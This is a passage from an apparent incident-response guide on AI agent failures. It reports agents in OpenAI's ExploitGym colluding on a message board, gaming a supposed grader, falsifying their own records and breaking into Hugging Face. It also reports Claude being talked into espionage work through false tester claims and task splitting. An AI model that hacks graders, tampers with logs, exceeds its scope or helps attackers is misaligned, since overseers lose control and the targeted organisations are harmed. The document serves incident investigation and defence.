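The retailer has no such test suite, but its question is also narrower. An engineer can tell an isolated copy of the agent to reach fake bank details by any route, first with the tools it had during the incident and then with the approval rule switched off. If the agent succeeds within an hour, the retailer knows that the real details were at risk. If it fails, the engineer should try again with more time and better instructions before drawing a conclusion. This test needs even stricter isolation than a replay, because the engineer has told the agent to use any route it can find.

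### The 32-step network attack

AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

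Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

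With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also has two published scores on The Last Ones, 2 of 10 in The Decoder's early report and 3 of 10 in AISI's later post, but that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

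AISI concluded from the newer checkpoint that a model's capability can jump notably without a new model release. If an incident involves a model called Mythos Preview, a responder who finds the figure of 3 in 10 may be reading about a weaker version. The effect of more computation also differed between versions. AISI found that the earlier checkpoint was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one had levelled off by that point. A result therefore applies to one version in one setup, and responders should record both next to the score.

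UK AISI and CAISI reported that by August, four publicly available closed models had completed the attack, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Money is no longer much of an obstacle, since AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or about $850 for ten attempts.

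The scores can overstate the hazard because the simulated network has no defenders and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. A real company's network may be much harder to attack. AISI concludes only that a model that completes the test can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. A low score may also understate the hazard. When a model stalls halfway, AISI can't tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track, a person who gives it occasional directions might get it much further.

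### Why biology takes months

The hacking tests measure what a model can do by itself. In biology, responders usually need to know how much a model would help a person do hands-on work, and they can't measure that in a week.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

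Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). This difference is well within chance, but it doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models reached more intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

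The participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, neither of which the participants had used. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because they gave the participants no specialised biology tools and only four hours of training in using the models.

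The delay comes from the human participants as much as from the laboratory work. The UK's AISI commissioned a randomised trial with 157 participants to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers with hacking. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, although its tasks needed only computers.

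After a model gives someone dangerous biological advice, responders have to rely on proxies to measure what it can do. The most direct proxy is expert review of what the model wrote. Experts can judge whether the advice is correct, whether anything essential is missing and whether an ordinary search would have found the same material. Two experts should review the text separately, and few other people should see it.

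Such a review can miss a good deal:

- Hands-on skill. A correct written procedure may still defeat a beginner. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video is better at showing people how to handle equipment.
- The user's knowledge. A beginner may not notice the model's mistakes. A trained scientist might correct them in minutes, so advice that an expert reviewer calls flawed could still help a skilled user.
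- Better questions. The reviewers see only the answers to what this user asked, so they too get a lower bound.
- Saved time. In one task, people with the models succeeded about six days earlier. A reviewer who asks only whether the advice makes success possible would overlook this.

Experts can also be wrong about how hard the work is. Before the trial, a panel of specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with the models would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high. But the researchers had expected one of the tasks, growing cells, to be difficult for beginners, and more than half of each group managed it.

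Tests of written work are quicker than a trial and can produce more alarming results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. This doesn't contradict the trial, because writing a procedure is only part of the work. Responders who have only a written test should say so in the assessment and not present a fivefold improvement in writing as a fivefold increase in danger. The trial's result also doesn't prove that a newer model is safe.

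### Developers' thresholds as reference levels

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will strengthen its protections. Knowing that a model has reached one can save responders some testing after an incident. For example, OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI, this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If an Astra agent with internet access and no cyber safeguards escapes its limits, responders can assume from the start that it has this ability, without running a simulated attack to find out whether ordinary company networks are at risk.

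OpenAI's rating is the closest thing in AI to the UN number on a tank of styrene, but it's a much less reliable guide to the hazard. The UN number describes the contents of every tank that carries it, whereas the rating describes the model and leaves out how each customer has set it up. A weaker model with an administrator's password might do far more damage than an Astra agent that can only propose refunds to a clerk.

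The rating also leaves out differences in safeguards. Astra refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so two customers can get different behaviour from the same model. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who can keep trying will still benefit from the remaining 8.5%. Responders should use the threshold to judge what the model could do, then check the tools, access and safeguards of the deployment involved in the incident.

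A model below a capability threshold may still be hazardous. The retailer's agent needed no hacking skill to pay out $37,600, and a cyber capability threshold doesn't help judge how much more money the agent could lose.

The developer also writes the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it. OpenAI's finding that Astra reached its threshold is fairly credible because it committed the company to stricter and more expensive protections. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a large increase in ability. The model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Irregular did this work with OpenAI. A developer's finding that its model falls short of a threshold deserves more scrutiny, because it spares the developer those costs and because a small token budget or a weak harness could produce it by accident. Before relying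 on such a finding, responders should ask which model version, token budget and tools the developer used, and whether the scores were still rising when the test stopped.

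## Reading agents' records at scale

Three people could read the retailer's 392 remaining conversations in a day or two. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading full-time would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They left most of the reading to AI models and then had to find out how far they could trust the results.

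### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and it intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated by leaving messages in a shared software repository, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

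ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, so many of the tasks were impossible. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to derive the right answer to any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI had never set up such a grader, but the agents spent most of their joint work trying to fool it, and the attack grew out of that work. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and on 13 July Hugging Face cut off those that were still active.

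OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. This is a better guide to the agents' propensity to join than 700 out of 1,200 (58%), because the 1,200 probably include agents that stopped running before the attack began. The attackers were less than 4% of all the agents that OpenAI launched, mainly because most agents never found the message board.

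### How the investigation worked

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. They agreed on terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion that Hugging Face had already detected and disclosed. OpenAI (2026) said in an update the same day that the assessment would inform its own technical report. By then OpenAI had stopped the test and shut down the research model, and it later paused other training, so the investigators' job was to explain the behaviour rather than stop it.

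Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. They had seven questions to answer:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them or only tested them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What reasoning did they write down, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
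- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. All seven are largely answerable from records, so the list was realistic for a few days' work. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended.

OpenAI mainly supplied the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. The copy had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could ask for more data, but they could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

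METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI first limited this use to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Assuming 2 million tokens per transcript, a model needs at least 65 minutes to read the full set once at the lowest limit and 6.5 minutes at the highest. The investigators ran twelve separate searches over the full set, so the highest limit could have cut the total reading time from 13 hours to about 80 minutes.

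The model's own safeguards also hindered the investigators at first, because a filter that blocks hacking can flag the transcript of a hacking incident as a request for help with hacking. OpenAI gave them a version of the model without the filter. Outside responders would benefit from arranging this access before an incident, since a provider may take days to approve it.

### Why the first transcripts were not enough

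The investigators made three visits, and their conclusions changed each time.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more, with the full message board arriving on the last day | Little with confidence, because they didn't know what was missing |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts (about 285) and the full message board | The main kinds of message and approximate times, and that most of the attackers' activity was missing from the transcripts |
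| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Who wrote and read which messages, how the agents divided the work, and how many joined the attack |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a sensible way to find out how the agents got in, but it gives a poor estimate of what share of them took part, because the search is more likely to pick out agents that did. It can also miss an agent that spent its time handing out work to others.

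To test how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board on their second visit and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15, or 40%. With so few messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%, so the transcripts might still have covered most of the attack. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and traced 25% of them, which narrows the interval to about 20% to 30%. Allowing for agents that the search had overlooked, it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

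Before the second visit, the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to continue without it, provided that their report stated what was missing. OpenAI chose this faster option, then changed course after the coverage estimate and invited them back. The new transcripts came from a much simpler search for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. It is easier to understand what this rule includes and leaves out than it is with a list of suspicious signs.

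Until they read the broader set of records, the investigators were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The records showed that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments. The investigators had seen the word all over the board and taken it for a stage in some large project. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE.

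Because the agents had organised through a shared service, responders needed to find every service that agents could use to reach each other, as well as isolate each machine better. Better isolation alone might have been enough if a few capable agents had each broken out separately.

### Checking for missing records and wrong times

On the third visit the investigators drew another 100 messages. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a probable author in six more, but could not trace the last one. Counting the probable authors, 99 of the 100 messages had authors in the set, which gives a 95% interval of about 95% to 99.8% for that share. The interval for the share of actions on record is lower, about 86% to 97%, because many transcripts had gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimated the two shares at well over 95% and a bit over 90%.

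The check works because the message board and the transcripts record the same events separately, so an agent missing from the transcripts can still appear on the board. The retailer can check its conversation logs against its payment ledger in the same way. If it draws 100 refunds at random and finds no saved conversation for 12 of them, its logs are missing roughly 12% of the conversations that led to refunds.

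A sample of messages can't reveal agents that never posted, so the check would have missed an agent that read the board and attacked Hugging Face without writing anything. Agents also communicated in other places, although OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of their unsanctioned messages within the repository software. The copy of the board may also be incomplete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

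They also needed to know when things had happened, since the order of events shows which agent started what. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each run. But agents had often looked up the time or received it from a website, and the investigators used these moments as fixed points. Suppose an agent learned at step 100 that it was 14:00 and at step 160 that it was 14:30. Assuming that it worked at a steady pace, step 120 took place at:

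14:00 + (120 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) × 30 minutes = 14:10

To test this method, the investigators hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easier to predict.

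The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were fixed points, which were right to within a few seconds. The other ten lay between fixed points, and their estimated times were right to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small number, but OpenAI's times came from outside the method, so they could have exposed a mistake that affected all 139,000 predictions.

### How well the searches worked

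For each of twelve searches, the investigators described a behaviour and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for it in every part of every transcript. The model listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. A second agent using the same model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked some of them up in the transcripts, and wrote a summary. The investigators then checked selected passages themselves. The estimate of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

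Accuracy varied considerably. A search for agents that had tried or considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents had acted on the idea. Another search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their own records, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The classifier was so bad at telling two kinds of cheating apart that the investigators merged them in their charts.

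Misses are more worrying than false alarms because nobody reads the passages that a model does not flag. Some agents had falsified parts of their own records, and an early search for deception missed this completely. A search for that behaviour alone found it in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), all apparently small experiments, but still missed a case that the investigators knew about.

Responders can estimate how many relevant records a model missed by reading a random sample of those it did not flag. For example, if a retailer has a model search 20,000 old conversations for unjustified refunds and it flags 500, responders would sample from the other 19,500.

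- Staff read 100 of the flagged conversations and confirm 60, so about 300 of the 500 are real.
- They read 300 of the 19,500 that the model did not flag and find three unjustified refunds, or 1%. This suggests about 195 misses.
- The search has therefore found about 300 ÷ (300 + 195), or 61%, of the unjustified refunds.

With only three misses in the sample, the true number of misses could plausibly be between about 65 and 565, which puts the search's success rate between 35% and 82%. The range is wide, but the retailer now knows that it can't treat the 500 as a complete list. For a very rare behaviour, a random sample will usually contain no misses, so staff can instead add a few known examples to the transcripts and check whether the search finds them.

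Ready-made tools can do much of this, so a team doesn't have to build its own software in the middle of an incident. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with logs from the Inspect evaluation framework, let a user describe a behaviour in words and have a language model search many transcripts for it. Each hit points to the passage so that a person can check it. Inspect Scout can also compare the model's answers with labels that people have assigned. The tools' accuracy depends on the model and the behaviour, so high accuracy on one kind of incident is weak evidence of high accuracy on another, and the team should still measure it on its own transcripts.

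Extra searches help only if someone has time to read the results. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages that were often hard to understand, and they often failed to put the most important findings near the top. The investigators admit they had no time to read and use much of the output from several searches, including those on team structures and large joint projects. With two days per visit, they might have learned more from six searches they could check properly.

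### When the analyst took part in the incident

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators list this as a limitation. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but doubt they would have detected any.

The investigators noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

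Ordinary mistakes were common too. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say people alone could not have done the work in the time available.

The US agencies' advice to check results with people and with a different family of models addresses this problem, but it came seven weeks after the report. Developers may hesitate to follow it because they would have to give confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. They could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines. The second model should read a random sample of transcripts without access to the first model's answers, and people should then read the passages on which the two disagree. Agreement is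 still imperfect evidence, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

Some of the findings deserve more trust than others. A person can confirm in a minute that a particular agent wrote a message Sol found. The reported sequence of events also broadly agrees with timelines that Hugging Face and OpenAI compiled from their own systems. The finding that agents very rarely reasoned about evading humans is much less certain, because it depends on Sol having detected such reasoning wherever it occurred. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that their own monitoring was still under way but had found nothing notable so far.

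### What OpenAI's report added

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and their agreement did not include checking its claims. OpenAI's report covers a much longer period, from the first warning signs in May to the company's response in late July, and much of this information could only have come from OpenAI.

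A quick assessment can stop too early, as these warning signs show. In May, agents in training runs began to leave each other notes in the shared repository, and late that month an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the repository. They took it offline, closed the flaw, removed the shared login and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages.

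Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Its July fixes addressed excessive access and a failed safeguard, but not the agents' tendency to look for ways around safeguards. The leaders responsible for incidents were not aware of the message board or why it mattered, so they had little reason to suspect the models.

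OpenAI also provides the best evidence on what triggered the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task came up there nearly 50 times as often as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. A business can use both findings without knowing anything about the attack, by checking what its own agent does when given an impossible task and a large reasoning budget.

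The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood told Fortune in a statement that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood's account has better support because they traced the agents' discussions over several days. It also implies a wider hazard, because a developer can keep answers away from its agents but still needs some way to check their work, and any such check could become a target.

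The reports also seem to conflict on the falsified records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log. A responder who has to rely on those transcripts needs to know whether they do, and neither report makes this clear.

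Forlini notes that OpenAI's 37-page account contains no code, unlike Hugging Face's, and omits the prompt and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. The investigators' 91-page report includes many messages but only summarises the instructions, which were that agents had to use one specified flaw and would fail if they took another route. Anthropic's reruns showed how much a single sentence about scope can change a model's behaviour, so outsiders can't easily judge how far OpenAI's wording contributed without seeing the prompt.

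For customers, the most important claim in OpenAI's report is that its products are much safer than the test setup. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and harness of its coding product reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. The investigators did not check either result, but they think the missing hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. If OpenAI's figures are correct, the hazard to people who use the coding product is far smaller than the July attack suggests. The figures are less reassuring for businesses that use the model with their own prompt and harness.

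### The dispute over independence

Critics object first to the investigation's narrow scope. The behaviour began in May and ended with agents in control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, but OpenAI set the dates the investigators could study, so they covered little more than a week of it. They also couldn't run the research model, so they couldn't do the kind of edited replay from which Anthropic learned most about its models.

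The other objection is to OpenAI's influence over the report. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. It also provided the analysis model and the free credits, and it will decide whom to invite after the next incident. Some critics conclude that nobody should call the report independent. They would prefer investigators with legal powers, like those who examine air crashes.

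The investigators concede part of this. They say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Their agreement allowed them to describe its terms and say whether any redaction mattered. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They think that bringing in outside researchers while a company is still investigating is very valuable, and that this case sets an excellent precedent.

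The coverage check is the best argument for their position. Outsiders showed that the first transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI confirmed this and handed over four times as many. If the investigators had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motives, which seems at least incomplete. But the critics are right that a company that chooses the questions can leave out the most damaging ones, however honestly the investigators answer the rest. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it is not an outside assessment of OpenAI's models or of how the company handles incidents.

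Wijk and colleagues name three questions about the models that their agreement excluded, including whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI's account of May and June suggests that it was, at least within OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has examined those earlier runs.

Reading records at scale can also help show how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased over the training that led to the research model. In some cases training had rewarded it. For instance, one agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) therefore describes the agents' actions as misaligned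 with the goals of their tasks, not just as a failure of containment. This explanation is plausible, and more credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but it depends on OpenAI's reading of its own data.

Neither report answers whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In one exchange, an agent vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Yet the agent that objected had itself found the stolen credentials and opened the way into Hugging Face. A few such cases can't show what the agents would refuse to do. Finding out would require rerunning the research model in isolation with more harmful options available. OpenAI has encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers, which protects against another escape but also prevents that test.

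## Tracing what was reached and what is still exposed

The retailer stopped its agent at 09:16 on Monday. By then the agent had paid out $37,600, and it may also have read customers' bank details, saved notes for later sessions or told people things that weren't true. Stopping the agent didn't undo any of this, so to find out who is still at risk, the engineers have to trace everything it touched and find every other place where the same hazard could cause harm.

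### Tracing backwards from the harm

The engineers can follow five steps:

1. List the credentials the agent could use during the incident, including any that it found or created.
2. For each credential, get the log of the system that accepted it. Start from the earliest date on which the fault could have existed. For the retailer this is Thursday's update, several days before the first wrong refund.
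3. For each system, work out what the agent read, changed or created there.
4. Identify the people concerned: whose details the agent read, whose money it moved and who received its messages.
5. If the agent picked up another credential on the way, such as a password in an order note, repeat the steps for that credential.

The engineers can then mark each system as reached, possibly reached or not reached. If a system has no usable log, they should mark it as possibly reached. Many databases record changes but not reads, so if the agent's login gave it access to the table of bank details, the retailer may be unable to rule out that the agent read every row.

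*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) recommends recording what each credential can reach in business terms as well as technical ones. "Can refund any of our 80,000 customers" is more useful to a manager than a list of permissions. Saul warns that teams without this record also can't tell which part of the business will stop working when they revoke a credential.

Some affected parties will be bystanders rather than the agent's final target. The US agencies' advice to notify compromised organisations still covers them, as National Law Review notes. For example, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials from only one of the 15 systems that installed its malicious package, but the owners of the other 14 still had to remove malicious code.

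### Tracing forwards to other systems

Where to look next depends on where the hazard lies.

| Where the hazard lies | Where else to look | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted on a supplier's page | Any agent that reads the page, whichever model it runs | The supplier, in its visitor logs |
| The harness | The retailer's other agents that share the code, and the harness vendor's other customers | Retailer and vendor |
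| The model | Every product that runs this version, and other versions with similar training | Provider |
| Weights that anyone can download | Private copies and modified versions | Nobody has a full list |

A provider knows which customers use a model version but seldom knows what they have connected it to. The customers know this, but they may not know which model is inside a product they bought. Guidance on AI supply chain risks from the NSA and its allies refers readers to CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials, a standard format for listing the models and data in a product, according to TechInformed. A company that keeps such lists can search them for a faulty model in minutes.

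To find out which other versions of the model share the fault, the provider can replay the incident with each version it still sells. Older versions matter as much as newer ones, because many customers delay upgrading.

Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove the old file, but copies on private machines will keep working. Responders should therefore assume that the hazard is permanent and concentrate on protecting the people and systems it could reach. Download counts are a poor measure of exposure, because a downloaded copy may never run or may serve a million people.

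The same hazard may exist at another company. Fortune (2026) reports that, in response to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its evaluation records on 23 July to see whether its own models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents it found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

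Anthropic's later and much wider search had two stages. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review. A retailer could do the same on a small scale by running a quick keyword search across all its agents' logs and then reading the matches carefully.

### What stays active after a shutdown

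An agent's work can go on causing harm after the agent has stopped. The retailer should check for at least five things:

- **Valid credentials.** Anyone who has a copy of the agent's access token can use it until someone revokes it. The US agencies tell developers to revoke credentials under their own control, so, as TechRadar's contributor points out, an affected organisation has to revoke the ones it issued itself.
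- **Scheduled jobs.** The agent may have queued refunds for Friday, or set up a webhook, which sends data to another program whenever a certain event occurs.
- **Changed files.** If the agent edited the returns policy, its replacement will read the edited version.
- **Stored memories.** Suppose the agent saved the note "refund lost parcels without checking". A different model connected to the same memory may follow this note too.
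- **Advice that people have already received.** The retailer can correct its website, but a wrong answer remains in the customer's inbox. The only remedy is to contact the customer.

The agencies also recommend that developers rebuild compromised environments from verified copies. This is safer than finding and reversing each change, because a search can miss some of them. But the retailer has to choose the copy carefully. A backup made on Sunday night may already contain the bad memory, while one from before Thursday's update would lack four days of genuine orders.

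A highly capable agent could also continue running after the developer shut down the original, if it had copied model weights or was running a model where nobody was monitoring it. National Law Review reports that the agencies are particularly concerned about agents that do either.

The shutdown can also leave work half finished. Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it. For example, if the retailer's agent had cancelled an order but not yet refunded the customer, the customer would have neither the goods nor the money. The engineers should therefore check the agent's last few actions before 09:16 by hand.

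### Estimating how many people are exposed

The payment ledger gives the retailer an exact count of wrong refunds. Bad advice leaves no such entry. Suppose staff notice that the agent told a customer that a recalled heater was safe to use, and trace the mistake to Thursday's update, which removed the recall list from the text that the agent receives. Before they have read the other conversations, they can estimate how many people are at risk (all the figures are invented):

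people exposed = sessions since the update × share about the heater × share of those in which the agent called it safe × people per household

40,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 2.5 = 600

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Basis | People exposed across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions since the update | 40,000 | 39,600–40,400 | Server log | 594–606 |
| Share about the heater | 2% | 1.1–3.6% | 10 of 500 random sessions | 330–1,080 |
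| Share of those in which the agent called it safe | 30% | 11–60% | 3 of those 10 | 220–1,200 |
| People per household | 2.5 | 2–3 | Rough guess | 480–720 |

The last column shows the results of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their estimates. The agent's error rate contributes the most uncertainty, because the top of its range gives more than five times as many exposed people as the bottom. The session count hardly matters. About 100 people would be exposed with all four inputs at their lowest, and about 2,600 with all four at their highest. The true number is unlikely to be close to either extreme, since every input would have to be wrong in the same direction.

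The staff should therefore spend the next hour on the error rate. They search the logs for the heater's name and product code, find 760 conversations and read a random sample of 200. The agent called the heater safe in 50 of these, or 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 31%. The estimate is now 760 × 0.25 × 2.5, or 475 people, with a range of about 380 to 590 due to uncertainty in the error rate. The search will have missed customers who wrote just "the thing I bought in March", so staff should also read a sample of the conversations it did not find.

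The estimate helps the retailer decide how urgent the problem is, but the retailer needs names and addresses to warn customers. Its order records list everyone who bought the heater, so it can email all of them without first finding out who asked the agent about it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

When people deliberately misuse a model, its developer may have to trace harm through systems it can't see. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it named GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for actors it has seen abusing AI (Anthropic, 2026).

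The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. An investigator who read only one session might have seen nothing wrong, so Anthropic had to look at the activity as a whole. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

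Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It found that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Investigators could not have compiled a reliable list of victims from the transcripts alone, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. A targeted organisation can check such a claim against its own login records, which is one reason to contact it early, even before the developer is sure.

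Banning the accounts did not remove the group's access to its victims. In one example from the report, Claude created a backdoor account in a victim's system, which only the victim could close. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Anthropic could see only activity that went through Claude, so it would not have seen another team use the backdoor without Claude. Claude had also kept detailed notes on the credentials and weaknesses it found, and the operators could presumably still read those notes after the ban.

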